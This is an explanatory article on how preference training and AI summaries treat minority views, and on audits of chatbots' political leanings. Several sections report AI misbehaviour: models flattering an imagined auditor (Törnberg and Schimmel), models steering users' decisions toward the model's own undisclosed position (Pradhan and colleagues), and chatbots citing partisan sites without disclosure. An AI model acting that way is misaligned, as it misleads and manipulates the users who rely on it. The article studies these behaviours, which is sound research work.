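Researchers tested Soft Preference Learning on versions of Mistral-7B, a fairly small language model. In one experiment, they drew 16 answers to each of 500 prompts and compared the results with those from DPO. The usual way to get more varied answers from a finished model is to raise its "temperature", which makes less likely words more common but soon produces gibberish. Soft Preference Learning offered a better trade-off between variety and quality than temperature did on all nine pairs of measures, but other sampling methods matched or beat it on three. Quality still fell as variety rose, and the best settings lay between standard training and full proportionality.

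Judging by the tests on school mathematics, the extra variety might mean worse answers for people who ask a chatbot a question only once, as most do. Given 128 attempts at each of the hardest problems, the best version of the new method solved 58%, compared with 49% for DPO. But on easy problems with a single attempt, the same version solved 24% and DPO solved 34%.

Users also don't learn that people disagree when a model gives each answer in proportion to its support. If 100 parents ask about bedtimes, 60 may be told A and 40 told B, with equal confidence. The minority view still appears in 40 of the conversations, but no parent sees both views.

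*Jackpot!* proposes maximal lotteries, which fix a different problem. A maximal lottery gives each answer a probability, chosen so that no other mixture of answers would beat it on average in a pairwise vote. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A by equal margins, each answer gets a probability of one third. If one answer beats every other, it is always chosen. In the bedtime example, A would therefore appear every time, which restores the majority's choice but represents the 40 raters who prefer B even less. Nash learning applies the same idea to language models by training a model to produce answers that raters prefer to those of competing models, including earlier versions of itself.

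### When raters accept several answers

Forcing raters to choose may also hide agreement. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examines this in Malaysia, where even the date of independence has more than one reasonable answer. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, then joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia in 1963.

In one study, 20 participants from different ethnic groups and regions judged chatbot answers to 107 prompts about subjects such as religion, language and work. Three participants saw each prompt with three answers, and could mark any number of the answers as acceptable. On 85 prompts (79%), at least two answers were each accepted by two or more participants. Keeping only the most popular answer would have discarded the others. For a question about solidarity with Gaza at work, all three participants accepted an answer that gave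 practical advice, and two also accepted one that weighed moral principle against career obligations.

The 79% figure is close to what chance would produce. Participants marked 65% of all the answers acceptable. If each rating had been independent, with a 65% chance of being "acceptable", about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more answers with majority support. On the stricter test, all three participants accepted more than one answer on 21% of prompts, compared with about 18% expected by chance. These figures therefore can't establish that the answers reflected shared cultural outlooks. The participants' written reasons are better evidence of that, but the paper presents only a few examples.

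Participants accepted more than one answer to the same prompt in 70% of cases. A comparison that requires them to pick one answer can't record this, so a developer who sees only the comparisons may mistake a mild preference for a rejection of the other answer.

Chua and colleagues didn't train a model, and in one respect their calculation is harsher on the runner-up than real preference training. A reward model scores the runner-up too, and two equally popular answers can get equal rewards. But tuning magnifies any gap between the rewards. In the bedtime example with two answers, a gap of 0.41 was enough to push the runner-up below 2%.

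### Training methods that protect groups

Another approach is to keep groups of raters apart until later in training. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) first tested what happens when the groups are combined. They used the language model GPT-4 to simulate two groups of raters with different preferences, and trained one reward model on both. The model predicted the second group's choices correctly 70% of the time when the groups were the same size, but only 42% of the time, which is worse than guessing, when the first group was ten times as large.

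The method starts with several reward models. It assigns each rater to the model that best predicts their choices, retrains each model on its assigned raters' choices, and repeats until the groups stop changing. It then tunes one language model by repeatedly finding the group with the lowest average reward and adjusting the language model towards that group's preferences. The method is named for its aim of maximizing the minimum average reward across groups.

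On one pair of simulated groups, the resulting model's answers beat the original model's 57.5% of the time by the first group's standards and 60% by the second's. Ordinary training with a ten-to-one imbalance between the groups scored 55% and 45%. This comparison may overstate the new method's advantage, because its reward models seem to have learned from groups of equal size. Ordinary training with equal groups scored 56% and 52%, so the new method still seems to benefit the second group, but by less.

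In another test, 80% of the simulated raters wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Ordinary training produced positive reviews that were too long, and MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were positive and short. This case was easy because a review can be both. But if one group wants the chatbot to recommend a strict bedtime and the other wants it to advise against one, no single recommendation will satisfy both groups.

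Protecting the worst-off group means giving up some improvements for everyone else. Suppose a change to a chatbot would make its answers one point better for 90% of users and one point worse for the 10% whom it already serves worst. The average would rise by 0.8 points, but a rule that protects the worst-off group would reject the change. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) proves more generally that training for the average can sacrifice any sufficiently small group, while training for the worst case prevents this but gives up some average quality. Training for the worst case also gives a lot of influence to any group that the developer recognizes, including one with cruel or mistaken preferences.

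Other methods separate the groups in different ways:

- Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, sorted 60 simulated raters into clusters and trained a reward model for each. Accuracy rose from 46.9% to 67.9%, and the gap between the best- and worst-served groups narrowed from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points. The paper describes one group as a majority, but each had 20 raters. The pooled model was also less accurate than a coin toss, so it was an easy one to beat, and they didn't tune a language model.
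- *PAFO* (2026) trains a reward model on everyone and then makes a copy for each minority group by training further on that group's choices. The developer needs to know which group each rater belongs to.
- *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) makes its change during tuning. It compares each answer's reward with other rewards from the same preference group, so that a larger group's scores don't set the standard for everyone.

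These methods need more information about raters than a record of which answer won, and some need a separate reward model for every group. Somebody also has to decide how many groups there are, though a rater may belong to the majority on bedtimes and a minority on religion. A small group that the developer overlooks gets no protection. Some of the methods can give different groups different answers, but this personalization doesn't settle what a chatbot should tell a user it knows nothing about.

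A reward model can also represent disagreement without sorting raters into groups. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained one to output a range of scores for each answer. They tested it on a collection of judgements in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, without labels showing which was which. By the model's estimate, hidden differences explained much more of the variation when the two sets were combined than when either was used alone. Scoring each answer by the low end of its range then reduced how often the model scored a harmful answer above a safe one, on prompts designed to defeat safety training, from 25% to 13%. Accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%.

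Scoring by the low end of the range works well for dangerous requests, where a strong objection is a good reason to hold back. On a contested moral question, it would favour whatever offends the fewest people, and might make answers even blander. It would probably be better to use the range as a warning that raters disagree, and have people review those questions before deciding what the chatbot should do.

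### What this implies for real chatbots

The mathematics assumes unlimited comparisons, a reward model that can give every answer any score, and tuning that reaches the best possible solution. Real reward models use the same internal settings to score millions of answers, so changing one score changes others. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that this can make a reward model rank two answers in the wrong order even when every rater agrees on the right order. Real tuning may also stop well short of the best possible solution. The 98% figure is therefore what the standard formula gives under ideal assumptions, not a measurement of any chatbot on sale.

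Besides using the standard formula, companies write rules for their models and may combine several kinds of feedback. The typical penalty weights that Slocum and colleagues list come from research published by 2024, and a company could use a different weight or method today.

Raters can prefer an answer without agreeing with the opinion in it. For example, a rater who favours strict bedtimes may choose a well-written case for flexibility over a rude or confused case for strictness. If raters mostly reward clarity and politeness, preference training could push a chatbot towards an opinion few of them hold, because the clearest answer happened to express it.

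Finally, a candidate answer can set out both sides. Suppose 100 raters rank three answers about a housing policy: "poor", "good", and one that explains the case for each. Sixty raters think the policy is poor and rank "good" last. Of these, 40 put "poor" first and 20 put the two-sided answer first. The other 40 raters rank "good" first, the two-sided answer second and "poor" last. The two-sided answer wins the Borda count with 120 points, against 100 for "poor" and 80 for "good". With a penalty weight of 0.1, the tuned chatbot would explain both sides about 93% of the time if it was equally likely to give each answer before tuning.

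If the 20 raters had put "poor" first and the two-sided answer second, the chatbot would have called the policy poor about 93% of the time. A researcher who asked both chatbots the same question 100 times would find their answers equally repetitive. An audit therefore has to examine what the answers contain, because repetition isn't evidence that they are one-sided.

Scoring each answer for agreement can miss this as well. To measure political variety, Slocum and colleagues had a language model rate answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". One statement was that people are ultimately divided more by class than by nationality. The DPO model discussed how class and nationality each divide people and concluded that both matter, and the rating model scored this answer as "disagree".

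## Whose views chatbots give on contested questions

When a chatbot calls a policy poor, the user usually can't tell whose judgement that is. Researchers can't look it up either, so they have to infer it by comparing many answers with poll results, political parties' positions, or the same model's answers to slightly different requests. The choice of comparison limits what they can find. For example, an audit that compares a chatbot only with Democrats and Republicans will place it nearer to one of them even if its answers resemble neither.

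### Opinion polls and the imagined questioner

In an influential early audit, *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) gave language models multiple-choice questions from the Pew Research Center's surveys of Americans. The leading models' answers resembled those of educated, liberal Americans more than those of the general public.

The audit measured resemblance by Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far answers would have to move, on average, to turn one set into another. Suppose a model always answers "agree", while half of a group answers "agree" and the other half the next option, "disagree". Half of the model's answers would have to move one step, so the distance is 0.5. The researchers then divided this distance by the longest possible move to compare questions with different numbers of options.

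In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) repeated the comparison with six newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Every model was closer to Democrats than to Republicans on most of the 1,540 questions (57% to 63%). On the 500 questions that divide the parties most, the share was 70% to 77%.

A model can answer more like Democrats than Republicans without having learned Democrats' views in particular. Suppose 90% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans agree with a statement, and the parties are the same size, so 70% of the public agrees. A model that matched the public would be 20 points from each party. A model that always gave the majority view would be 10 points from the Democrats and 50 from the Republicans. Preference training can exaggerate a majority, which could explain some of the apparent partisanship. This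 exaggeration couldn't explain a Democratic lean on questions where most Americans side with Republicans, so it would help if audits reported those questions separately.

Törnberg and Schimmel then kept the questions the same and changed who was asking. In one version, the prompt began "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question."

| Who is asking | Questions on which the model is closer to Democrats |
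|---|---|
| Nobody in particular | 70–77% |
| A university researcher studying AI | Within 5 points of the above |
| A progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| A conservative Republican | 14–43% |

They also asked the models to describe the person behind the plain version of the prompt. Of 353 replies, 94% described a researcher, pollster or academic. In a separate test on 30 questions, 75% of replies named the answer Democrats prefer as the one this person wanted to hear. Törnberg and Schimmel conclude that part of the leaning found by earlier audits is sycophancy, meaning that the models tell an imagined liberal academic what that person seems to want to hear.

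The evidence for that explanation is mixed. The researchers acknowledge that a model's description of the questioner may have little to do with how it produced its answer. They also argue that the models which initially leaned furthest left moved furthest right for the Republican, as accommodation would predict. But those models would also have moved furthest if the Republican prompt simply brought every model to the same position. Some models may have read the prompt as a request to answer like a conservative Republican. The experiment does show that an audit with one standard prompt can't predict the answers a conservative will get.

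### In the middle of Swedish politics

People more often ask chatbots to write something than to answer multiple-choice questions. For *IssueBench*, Röttger et al. (2026) built 2.49 million prompts by combining real users' writing requests, such as "write a blog about", with 212 political issues. The ten models they tested had very similar leanings. On the issues where they compared the models with US voters, all ten were closer to Democrats, so this leaning also appears outside multiple-choice tests.

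Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026), in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, adapted this method for Sweden's parliamentary election of September 2026. They combined 107 propositions, such as "Sweden should adopt the euro", with 77 writing tasks. They asked six models to write each text once with no stated direction, once in favour and once against, making 148,302 attempts. Another model graded the texts on a five-point scale from 2 (entirely in favour of the proposition) to −2 (entirely against). The researchers had prepared a sample for people to check, but had not finished that check when they published.

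The models usually followed an explicit instruction to argue for or against a proposition. Without one, GPT, the model behind ChatGPT, mostly wrote neutral or mixed texts, which made up at least half of its output on 77 of the 107 propositions. On 50 propositions, at least half of Grok's texts were entirely in favour. Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and Mistral resembled one another closely, while Grok differed most on migration, crime and gender. The table gives average scores for texts written without an instruction to argue for either side.

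| Proposition | Average of the other five models | Grok |
|---|---|---|
| Health and school staff must report undocumented migrants | −0.03 | 1.22 |
| Introduce a third legal gender | 0.83 | −0.46 |
| Repeal the Gender Recognition Act | 0.79 | 1.92 |
| Ban burqas and niqabs in public | 0.54 | 1.36 |
| Allow prison sentences for children | 0.63 | 1.40 |

The middle column oddly combines support for a third legal gender with support for repealing a law that conservatives want to repeal, probably because of how the requests were worded. The paper's example of a prompt without a direction asks for an essay on *why* Sweden should adopt the euro, which already suggests that it should. No model wrote mostly against any proposition under these conditions. Grok's difference from the others is more informative, because all six models received the same wording and Grok moved in the conservative direction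 on both gender proposals.

The researchers also compared the models with Sweden's eight parliamentary parties. The Social Democrats, the largest party, were nearest to all six models, though Grok was almost equally close to the conservative Moderates. None of the differences between parties was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. Bruinsma said in Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) that the models tend to land near the centre of Swedish politics.

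The way the study measured distance makes this result hard to interpret. The voter questionnaires that supplied the parties' positions had no neutral option, so every party is 1 or 2 points from zero on every issue. A model that wrote neutral texts would be 1 to 2 points from each party on average, and nearest to whichever party gave the mildest answers. The actual distances ranged from 1.45 to 1.92. The models' nearness to the Social Democrats may therefore reflect how mildly that party answered as much as which policies it supports.

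On a single proposition, none of the eight parties took the middle position, just as none of the 100 raters gave the rating of 4.25. The average can also hide one-sided texts, and a user receives a single text rather than the average. On the third legal gender, Grok's score of −0.46 looks mildly negative, but 31 of its 74 completed texts gave only one side, 11 in favour and 20 against.

The political middle also depends on the country. Bruinsma and colleagues point out that Sweden is further left than the United States on taxes and welfare, so the same essay could be centrist in Stockholm and left-wing in Washington. The middle can also move after an election, even if no one has found a better argument. If a company aims for the middle, the current party system determines which views it treats as moderate.

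Models may also understate the differences between groups when a user asks what those groups think. *How Large Language Models Systematically Misrepresent American Climate Opinions* (2025) found that models overestimated concern about climate change among less-concerned groups and underestimated it among more-concerned ones. They also predicted the same difference between men and women in every racial group, which matched survey responses for White and Hispanic Americans but not for Black Americans.

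A chatbot that writes centrist essays may still favour a party when asked to choose one. According to the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026), a Danish analysis found that popular chatbots, including ChatGPT and Gemini, tended to favour certain parties when users asked whom to vote for. This doesn't contradict the Swedish results, because the task was different.

### The developer's influence

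Grok's position may reflect what its developer wanted. Moa Johansson, who co-wrote the Swedish study, said in the Chalmers University of Technology release that Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes Grok, has called for the chatbot to reflect his political views more closely. The results fit that explanation, but an audit of finished texts can't show which part of the training caused them.

Scientific American's *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Has Started Reciting Climate Denial Talking Points* describes an earlier version of Grok that promoted fringe climate views in a way previous versions hadn't. When a reporter asked about it, the chatbot replied that xAI had tried to make it "politically neutral", which could amplify minority views. xAI didn't comment, and a chatbot's account of its own training is weak evidence. If the account was right, xAI produced false balance on a factual question while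 trying to be neutral.

### Keeping what already exists

A comparison with political parties can miss leanings that don't belong to any of them. In *Large language models exhibit status quo bias in climate-relevant advice*, Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović tested whether models favour whatever is already in place. ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) gives the example of a political staffer who asks a chatbot whether wind turbines should have to pause while birds migrate, which would reduce their emissions savings by 1%. The chatbot advises against it. If the pause is already policy and the staffer asks about repealing it, the same chatbot advises keeping it.

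The researchers wrote 24 scenarios of this kind, covering animal welfare, biodiversity, consumer freedoms and equality. They varied the size of the trade-off from 1% to 100% and described each measure once as new and once as existing. Across 28,800 answers from six models, the advice was to go ahead about 70% of the time for existing policies and 34% for new ones. (The study also reports that the odds were 7.5 times higher, but that is a ratio of odds. The rate itself about doubled.)

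If only the merits of the trade-off mattered, the two rates would be the same. A gap of 36 points means that in at least 36% of the matched pairs, the model advised keeping a policy it didn't advise adopting. Some preference for existing policies is reasonable, since repealing them takes work and somebody presumably had a reason for introducing them. But a user who sees only one version of the question won't know that the answer depended on this preference.

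ScholarPeer reports no strong sign of the same bias in advice on recipes or home heating. For cars, the models were more likely to suggest an electric one to a user whose old car was electric, but the researchers call that finding tentative. The University of Waterloo's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026) adds that the models recommended electric cars more often to users in Norway than in Canada, but in both countries less often than people were already buying them. Perhaps the models had learned too much from older text, written when fewer people drove electric cars.

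People also tend to prefer existing arrangements, but the models don't just copy people. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* reports that models were more likely than people to endorse doing nothing in moral dilemmas, even when acting might help more people. The models also leaned towards answering "no", so rewording a question could reverse their advice. In the Swedish study, by contrast, when the request gave no direction, five of the six models wrote mostly in favour of 20 or more propositions, and none wrote mostly against any. Which way a model leans seems to depend partly on whether the user asks for a decision or a piece of writing.

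### The same request in sixteen languages

Someone who asks for a neutral article in Greek may get a different balance of views from someone who asks in English. Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues tested this in *Clash of Languages* (2026) with 11 models, 16 languages and 14 topics. For each combination, the model wrote ten passages supporting a position, ten opposing it and ten following neutral instructions. The researchers converted the passages into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and trained a simple classifier to separate the supporting passages from the opposing ones. They used the classifier to locate the neutral passages between the two sides, and they call the average location the neutral point.

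Language accounted for 62% of the systematic variation in the neutral point, and the choice of model for only 12%. Hardly any of the variation due to language came from a language shifting the neutral point the same way on every topic. Two languages that differed in one direction on democracy might differ in the other direction on immigration. The pattern was similar across models, so switching to another company's chatbot wouldn't remove it.

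But only 12% of the variation was systematic. The other 88% was between passages that the same model wrote in the same language on the same topic. Amayuelas and colleagues attribute this 88% to differences in how the ten prompts phrased the request, because it remained when they removed the randomness from the models' output. One neutral-sounding answer is therefore a poor guide to what a model usually writes, even in one language.

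The neutral points matched measures of cultural values no better than chance, so there is no evidence here that a Thai speaker gets a Thai view. The translations may explain some of the differences between languages. Replacing one word in the prompt with a near-synonym moved the neutral point by 0.16 units, compared with 0.28 for changing the language and 0.09 for changing the model. The scale also differs for each combination, because the model wrote the passages at both ends. If a model wrote a milder opposing case in Thai, the neutral point could move even if the neutral passages had the same content as in English. The study can therefore show inconsistency between languages, but it can't show which language's version is further left.

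In a separate test, a language model judged whether the supporting and opposing passages were equally helpful. It rated 14.5% of the pairs uneven, and uneven pairs were most common on gender, immigration and climate change. In all 11 models, the uneven pairs mostly favoured the supporting side, for example the case for environmental policies. Two other judge models gave different amounts of unevenness, but the favoured side and the most uneven topics were the same.

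### Advice that leans towards the model's own choice

In all these audits, researchers ask for opinions or texts. Advice is different because the user has a decision to make, and often already leans one way. Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026), in *Advising or Convincing?*, used 220 questions without a correct answer, on public policy, moral dilemmas, etiquette, software and the authority of AI. They first made six models choose a side, and treated the choice as the model's own position. In fresh conversations, they asked the models to argue for a given side, help with a hypothetical question, and advise on a decision the user faced. In the last two kinds of request, the user mentioned leaning towards one side.

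In one example, the model Qwen chose REST over GraphQL, two ways for programs to request data from each other. It wrote a strong argument for GraphQL when a user asked for one, but argued for REST when a user who leaned towards GraphQL asked for help deciding.

The researchers scored each reply from −4 to 4, with positive numbers favouring the side the model had chosen. For example, if the model chose REST, a user who leans towards REST might get a reply scoring 3, and one who leans towards GraphQL might get a reply scoring 1. The average, 2, measures how far the replies favour the model's choice, and half the difference, 1, measures how far they follow the user. When asked to argue for a given side, the models did so almost perfectly (3.87 out of 4), and their own choices made almost no difference. When users wanted help with a question or decision, all six models' replies shifted towards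 the model's own choice.

The pull was more than four times as strong on moral questions as on public policy. The models differed widely on policy. GPT, Qwen and Ministral mostly followed the user's lean, as Törnberg and Schimmel would expect. Grok pushed its own choice. Claude Sonnet 5 and Muse Glimmer gave no verdict in about 88% of their replies. One chatbot could therefore tell a conservative and a progressive that each is right, another could give both the same opinion, and a third could give neither a verdict.

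Forced-choice tests can mislead, as the results for the two models that gave no verdict show. When Pradhan and colleagues made them choose a side on policy questions, Muse took a strong position on 73% of them and Sonnet on 4%. But Muse didn't state a view of its own in any of its 282 scored replies about policy. The two models would therefore look very different on a questionnaire but much alike to someone asking for help with a policy question.

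When a user disagreed with the side the model had chosen, 46% of the replies criticized the user's view one-sidedly, compared with 16% when the user agreed. The models seldom mentioned their own position, and in 85% of the critical replies to hypothetical questions, they didn't state a view as their own. Sonnet stated one in 42% of its critical replies, and Muse in none.

The "disclosure" label, though, measures whether a reply is phrased as the model's own opinion, not whether that opinion matches the model's earlier choice. Adding "in my view" would be enough for a reply to get the label. The classifiers applied it to 99% of the arguments that models wrote on request, including arguments for the side the model hadn't chosen. Language models did all the scoring, and nobody had yet checked their labels against people's.

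Pradhan and colleagues tested whether a model's choice of side affects its internal processing, using the three models whose internals they could access. They trained a probe, a simple classifier, on activations, the numbers a model computes while processing a prompt. The probe predicted whether the position in the prompt matched the side the model had chosen. On policy questions, it was right 88% of the time for Ministral, compared with 53% for a baseline. Ministral's replies followed the user almost perfectly, so the probe detected something that the text didn't show. A probe trained on one kind of request also worked on the others.

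A probe shows that information is present, but not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, the researchers took the difference between the average activations for matching and non-matching prompts, then pushed the model's activations in the opposite direction while it wrote, a method called steering. Steering moved Qwen's average score on hypothetical questions from 1.29 in favour of its own choice to 1.76 against it. Ministral's advice also reversed, while Muse's barely changed. A random push of the same strength had almost no effect, and steering didn't change arguments the models wrote for a given side.

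This is good evidence that the direction *can* change advice, but weaker evidence that the models normally rely on it, because deleting the direction had no effect. The researchers suggest that the model stores the same information in several places. The full push also garbled about half of Ministral's replies, although a push half as strong moved its advice the same way and left 96% usable. All the prompts were in English, with one template for each kind of request. Every user who wanted help stated a lean, so the tests can't show how strongly these models would steer someone who was undecided.

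### Real accounts before an election

Many chatbots remember earlier conversations, so they can also adapt to users who don't say what they think. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), by Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), tested this with 160 ChatGPT users in five US states with competitive Senate races. In the last days before the November 2026 midterm elections, the participants installed a browser extension that asked each question through their own accounts, twice with memory on and twice with memory off. Two AI judges that weren't told the memory setting rated the answers from −3 (favours Democrats) to 3 (favours Republicans).

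Asking twice mattered because ChatGPT rarely gives exactly the same answer to a repeated question. Answers with and without memory differed in slant more than two answers without memory did, but only by about 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. With memory on, answers also moved towards the participant's party by 0.10 standard deviations. ChatGPT gave an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to questions about how to vote. The researchers think most of the slant came from what the answers emphasized, since the sources and tone hardly changed.

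These preliminary effects are far smaller than those Törnberg and Schimmel found, probably because a history of ordinary conversations reveals less about someone's politics than "As a conservative Republican" does. CITP's design has the advantage of testing the product people actually use, with whatever information it has about them. But it measures only what memory adds to the slant, so it wouldn't detect a bias shared by all four answers.

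### Partisan publishers

When a chatbot searches the web, its answer may also depend on who published the pages it finds. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) describes an audit by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. NewsGuard's analysts, who wrote about the audit in *POLITICO*, checked 168 election answers from seven chatbots for citations of twelve sites that resemble local newspapers but have political backers. The chatbots cited at least one of these sites in 48.2% of the answers, and disclosed that a site was partisan in only one answer. In 7.7% of the answers, a partisan site was the only source named in the text.

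The rates ranged from 70.8% for ChatGPT (17 of 24 answers) to 29.2% for Grok (7 of 24). With so few answers, repeating the test could easily change the ranking. NewsGuard chose prompts that involved the twelve sites, so the overall rate doesn't apply to election questions in general. It also counted citations rather than measuring slant, and a chatbot might cite a partisan site only for the date of a debate. NewsGuard has a commercial interest in the problem because it sells a browser extension that shows its ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini.

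Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of the answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. According to Novaknown, NewsGuard noted that the progressive networks had published much more often during the period. If that explains the difference, the imbalance came from the supply of articles rather than from a political preference learned in training. A group with enough money could then increase its share by publishing more.

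*Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, NPR, 2026) reports that ChatGPT also picked up sites of unknown origin that targeted important House races, while Google's products avoided promoting them. Companies can apparently keep such sites out of their answers, but only by deciding which publishers count as news.

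## What happens to minority views when AI summarises many people

A council that receives thousands of replies to a public consultation may ask a language model to summarize them. Unlike someone who asks a chatbot whether a policy is good, the council knows that the summary should represent many people's views, and it can check it against the replies. But it probably wanted a summary because nobody had time to read all the replies.

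### How a summary loses a view

Suppose a council asks 100 residents whether to close a shopping street to cars. Seventy support the closure because they want cleaner air and safer crossings. Eighteen oppose it because they think the shops would lose customers. The remaining 12 oppose it because they, or people they care for, can't walk far enough to reach the pharmacy. A summary could leave out some or all of what these 12 people think.

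| What the summary loses | Example |
|---|---|
| The whole view | "Residents want the street closed for cleaner air and safer crossings." |
| Its strength | "Residents support the closure but would like the council to consider access." |
| Its reasons | "Most residents support the closure, but some oppose it." |
| Its share of support | "Residents mentioned cleaner air, safer crossings and access to the pharmacy." |

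The request to "consider access" makes opponents look like supporters with a reservation. "Some oppose it" is accurate but omits that an exemption for disabled drivers might satisfy 12 of the 30 opponents. The council needs the number of opponents to judge whether the plan is popular, but the reason matters more for identifying such an exemption, since a single resident could have pointed out the problem.

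Giving each view space in proportion to its support works for small consultations but not for large ones. In a 200-word summary, 12 people out of 100 would get 24 words, enough to explain about the pharmacy. Five people out of 1,000 would get one word, so the summary can include their reason only if it gives them more than a proportional share.

### Summaries of up to 1,000 opinions

In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested how well 18 language models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, summarize opinions. They recruited 300 Americans for each of ten questions. Five asked people to take a side, for example on accepting more refugees, and five were open-ended, such as how AI had changed their lives.

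To score the summaries, the researchers asked another 4,500 participants to write an opinion on one of the questions, read a summary and rate how well it reflected their perspective. They then trained a small language model to predict these ratings from the question, the opinion and the summary. Across all the qualities that participants rated, its predictions correlated with their ratings at about 0.48. That is accurate enough to compare averages over many opinions, but not to tell whether a summary includes a particular person's view.

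To look more closely at minority views, Zhu and colleagues collected 1,000 new opinions on whether the Trump administration's tariffs would be good or bad for the country, and another 1,000 on how AI had changed people's lives. They also asked participants whether their opinion differed from that of most Americans, and counted those who answered "yes" as the minority. Every model represented the minority less well than the other participants. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap reached 0.08 on the tariff question and was about 0.02 on the AI question. Those gaps correspond to about 0.6 and 0.2 points on the human raters' five-point scale.

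People can be wrong about what most others think, so the researchers also tried a statistical definition. They converted the opinions into numbers that represent their meaning and counted the outliers, those far from the rest, as the minority. With this definition, the gaps were about 0.03 and 0.04. The minority groups identified by the two definitions overlapped by less than 10%. Across all ten original questions, with 300 opinions each, the average gap was 0.036 for statistical outliers and 0.001 for groups chosen at random.

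The direction of the finding seems solid, since it appears under both definitions and in every model. Its meaning for a reader is less clear, because an outlier may hold a rare view or may hold a common one and express it oddly. A supporter of tariffs might also give a low rating to a summary that states their case perfectly but spends most of its length on the case against tariffs. The scores therefore can't show whether the models omitted minority views, softened them or just gave them less room. The study didn't include summaries written by people, so it can't show whether people would have done better.

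The order of the opinions doesn't seem to matter much, although the paper's abstract mentions it as a source of bias. In tests of two models on lists of 500 and 1,000 opinions, views near the start scored no better or worse than views near the end.

Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, support using AI in public consultations, arguing that it could let far more people take part in serious political discussion, but they acknowledge that summaries often underrepresent minority views. They want AI to help people deliberate without making judgements for them, and they think summarizing does this. That seems too generous, because choosing which of 1,000 opinions to mention is a judgement, and people who read only the summary can't easily revise it.

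### The Habermas Machine

One way to protect minorities is to let people object to a summary before it becomes final. Researchers at Google DeepMind and several universities built a system that does this and called it the Habermas Machine, after Jürgen Habermas, the theorist who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it on more than 5,000 people in the UK, usually in groups of five. They discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The procedure takes about 15 minutes per question:

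1. Each participant privately writes a short paragraph giving an opinion and reasons.
2. A language model writes many candidate statements on behalf of the group.
3. A reward model predicts how each participant would rank the candidates, based on what that person wrote.
4. The system combines the predicted rankings as if they were votes, and shows the participants the statements that do best.
5. The participants rank these statements themselves, and each privately writes a critique of the winner.
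6. The system writes revised statements using the opinions, the critiques and the first winner, and the participants rank those too.

Each person's predicted ranking stays separate until the vote, whereas an ordinary reward model merges everyone's preferences into one score. Unlike the Borda count, the voting rule also gives the same result no matter how many near-copies of a statement the model writes.

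Participants preferred the revised statement to the original 64% to 68% of the time. They might have done so because they had put more work into it, so the researchers ran another experiment in which some of the revised statements came from a version of the system that hadn't received the critiques. Participants ranked those statements lower than the ones based on the critiques.

Tessler and colleagues measured how much the minority influenced the group statements. They used numerical representations of the text to place every opinion and statement on a line from "disagree" to "agree", then calculated which mixture of the majority's and minority's positions would fall at the same point as the group statement. On average, the minority made up 29% of a group. Its weight in this mixture was 0.29 for the first statements, matching its share of the group, and 0.36 for the revised ones. The critiques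 apparently moved the statements towards the people who had objected.

This is encouraging, but the measure doesn't distinguish a fair report of a disagreement from an averaged view. Suppose supporters of closing the street are at 1 on the line and opponents are at 0. A statement with a minority weight of 0.36 is at 0.64. It could be there because it explains both sides' reasons and gives the opponents about a third of the space, or because it recommends closing the street only at weekends, which nobody asked for.

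The study also compared the machine with human mediators. In 75 groups of six, the researchers chose one member at random to mediate, trained that person to write group statements, and offered a bonus for each statement the group preferred. The other members preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. Outside raters thought the machine's statements captured the majority's perspective better, but found no clear difference in whether they included the minority view. The mediators were not professionals and didn't receive critiques, so a skilled mediator who had read critiques might have given the minority more weight than the machine did.

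Participants' own opinions also moved closer together. In one set of groups, the share in which everyone was on the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Opinions didn't converge when participants only read what the others had written, without a group statement. Among groups that began with a disagreement, the majority grew more often (in 29% to 32% of discussions) than the minority did (in 20% to 26%). In a later trial with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population, support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, so a minority view became the majority view.

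A government that received only the final statement wouldn't know about this movement. It might reasonably want to know whether the group agreed from the start or only after an hour with an AI mediator.

Minority views could be more easily lost in larger groups. The essay *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* warns that a system trying to please a very large group might produce short, bland statements. It suggests dividing 1,000 residents into 100 virtual tables of ten, finding a statement for each table, and then combining the statements in stages, so that residents can inspect the result at each stage. But if 100 residents share an unusual view and one sits at each table, every table's statement could leave that view out. A view held by a tenth of the residents would then disappear before the second stage.

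### Agreement without discussion

The participants in these experiments never spoke to each other. Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, objects that a high ranking shows only that people like a statement. It doesn't show whether they understood each other's reasons and found common ground, or whether the model found wording that everyone could accept. In the street example, all 100 residents might endorse "any change should protect both safety and local trade" and still disagree about whether to close the street.

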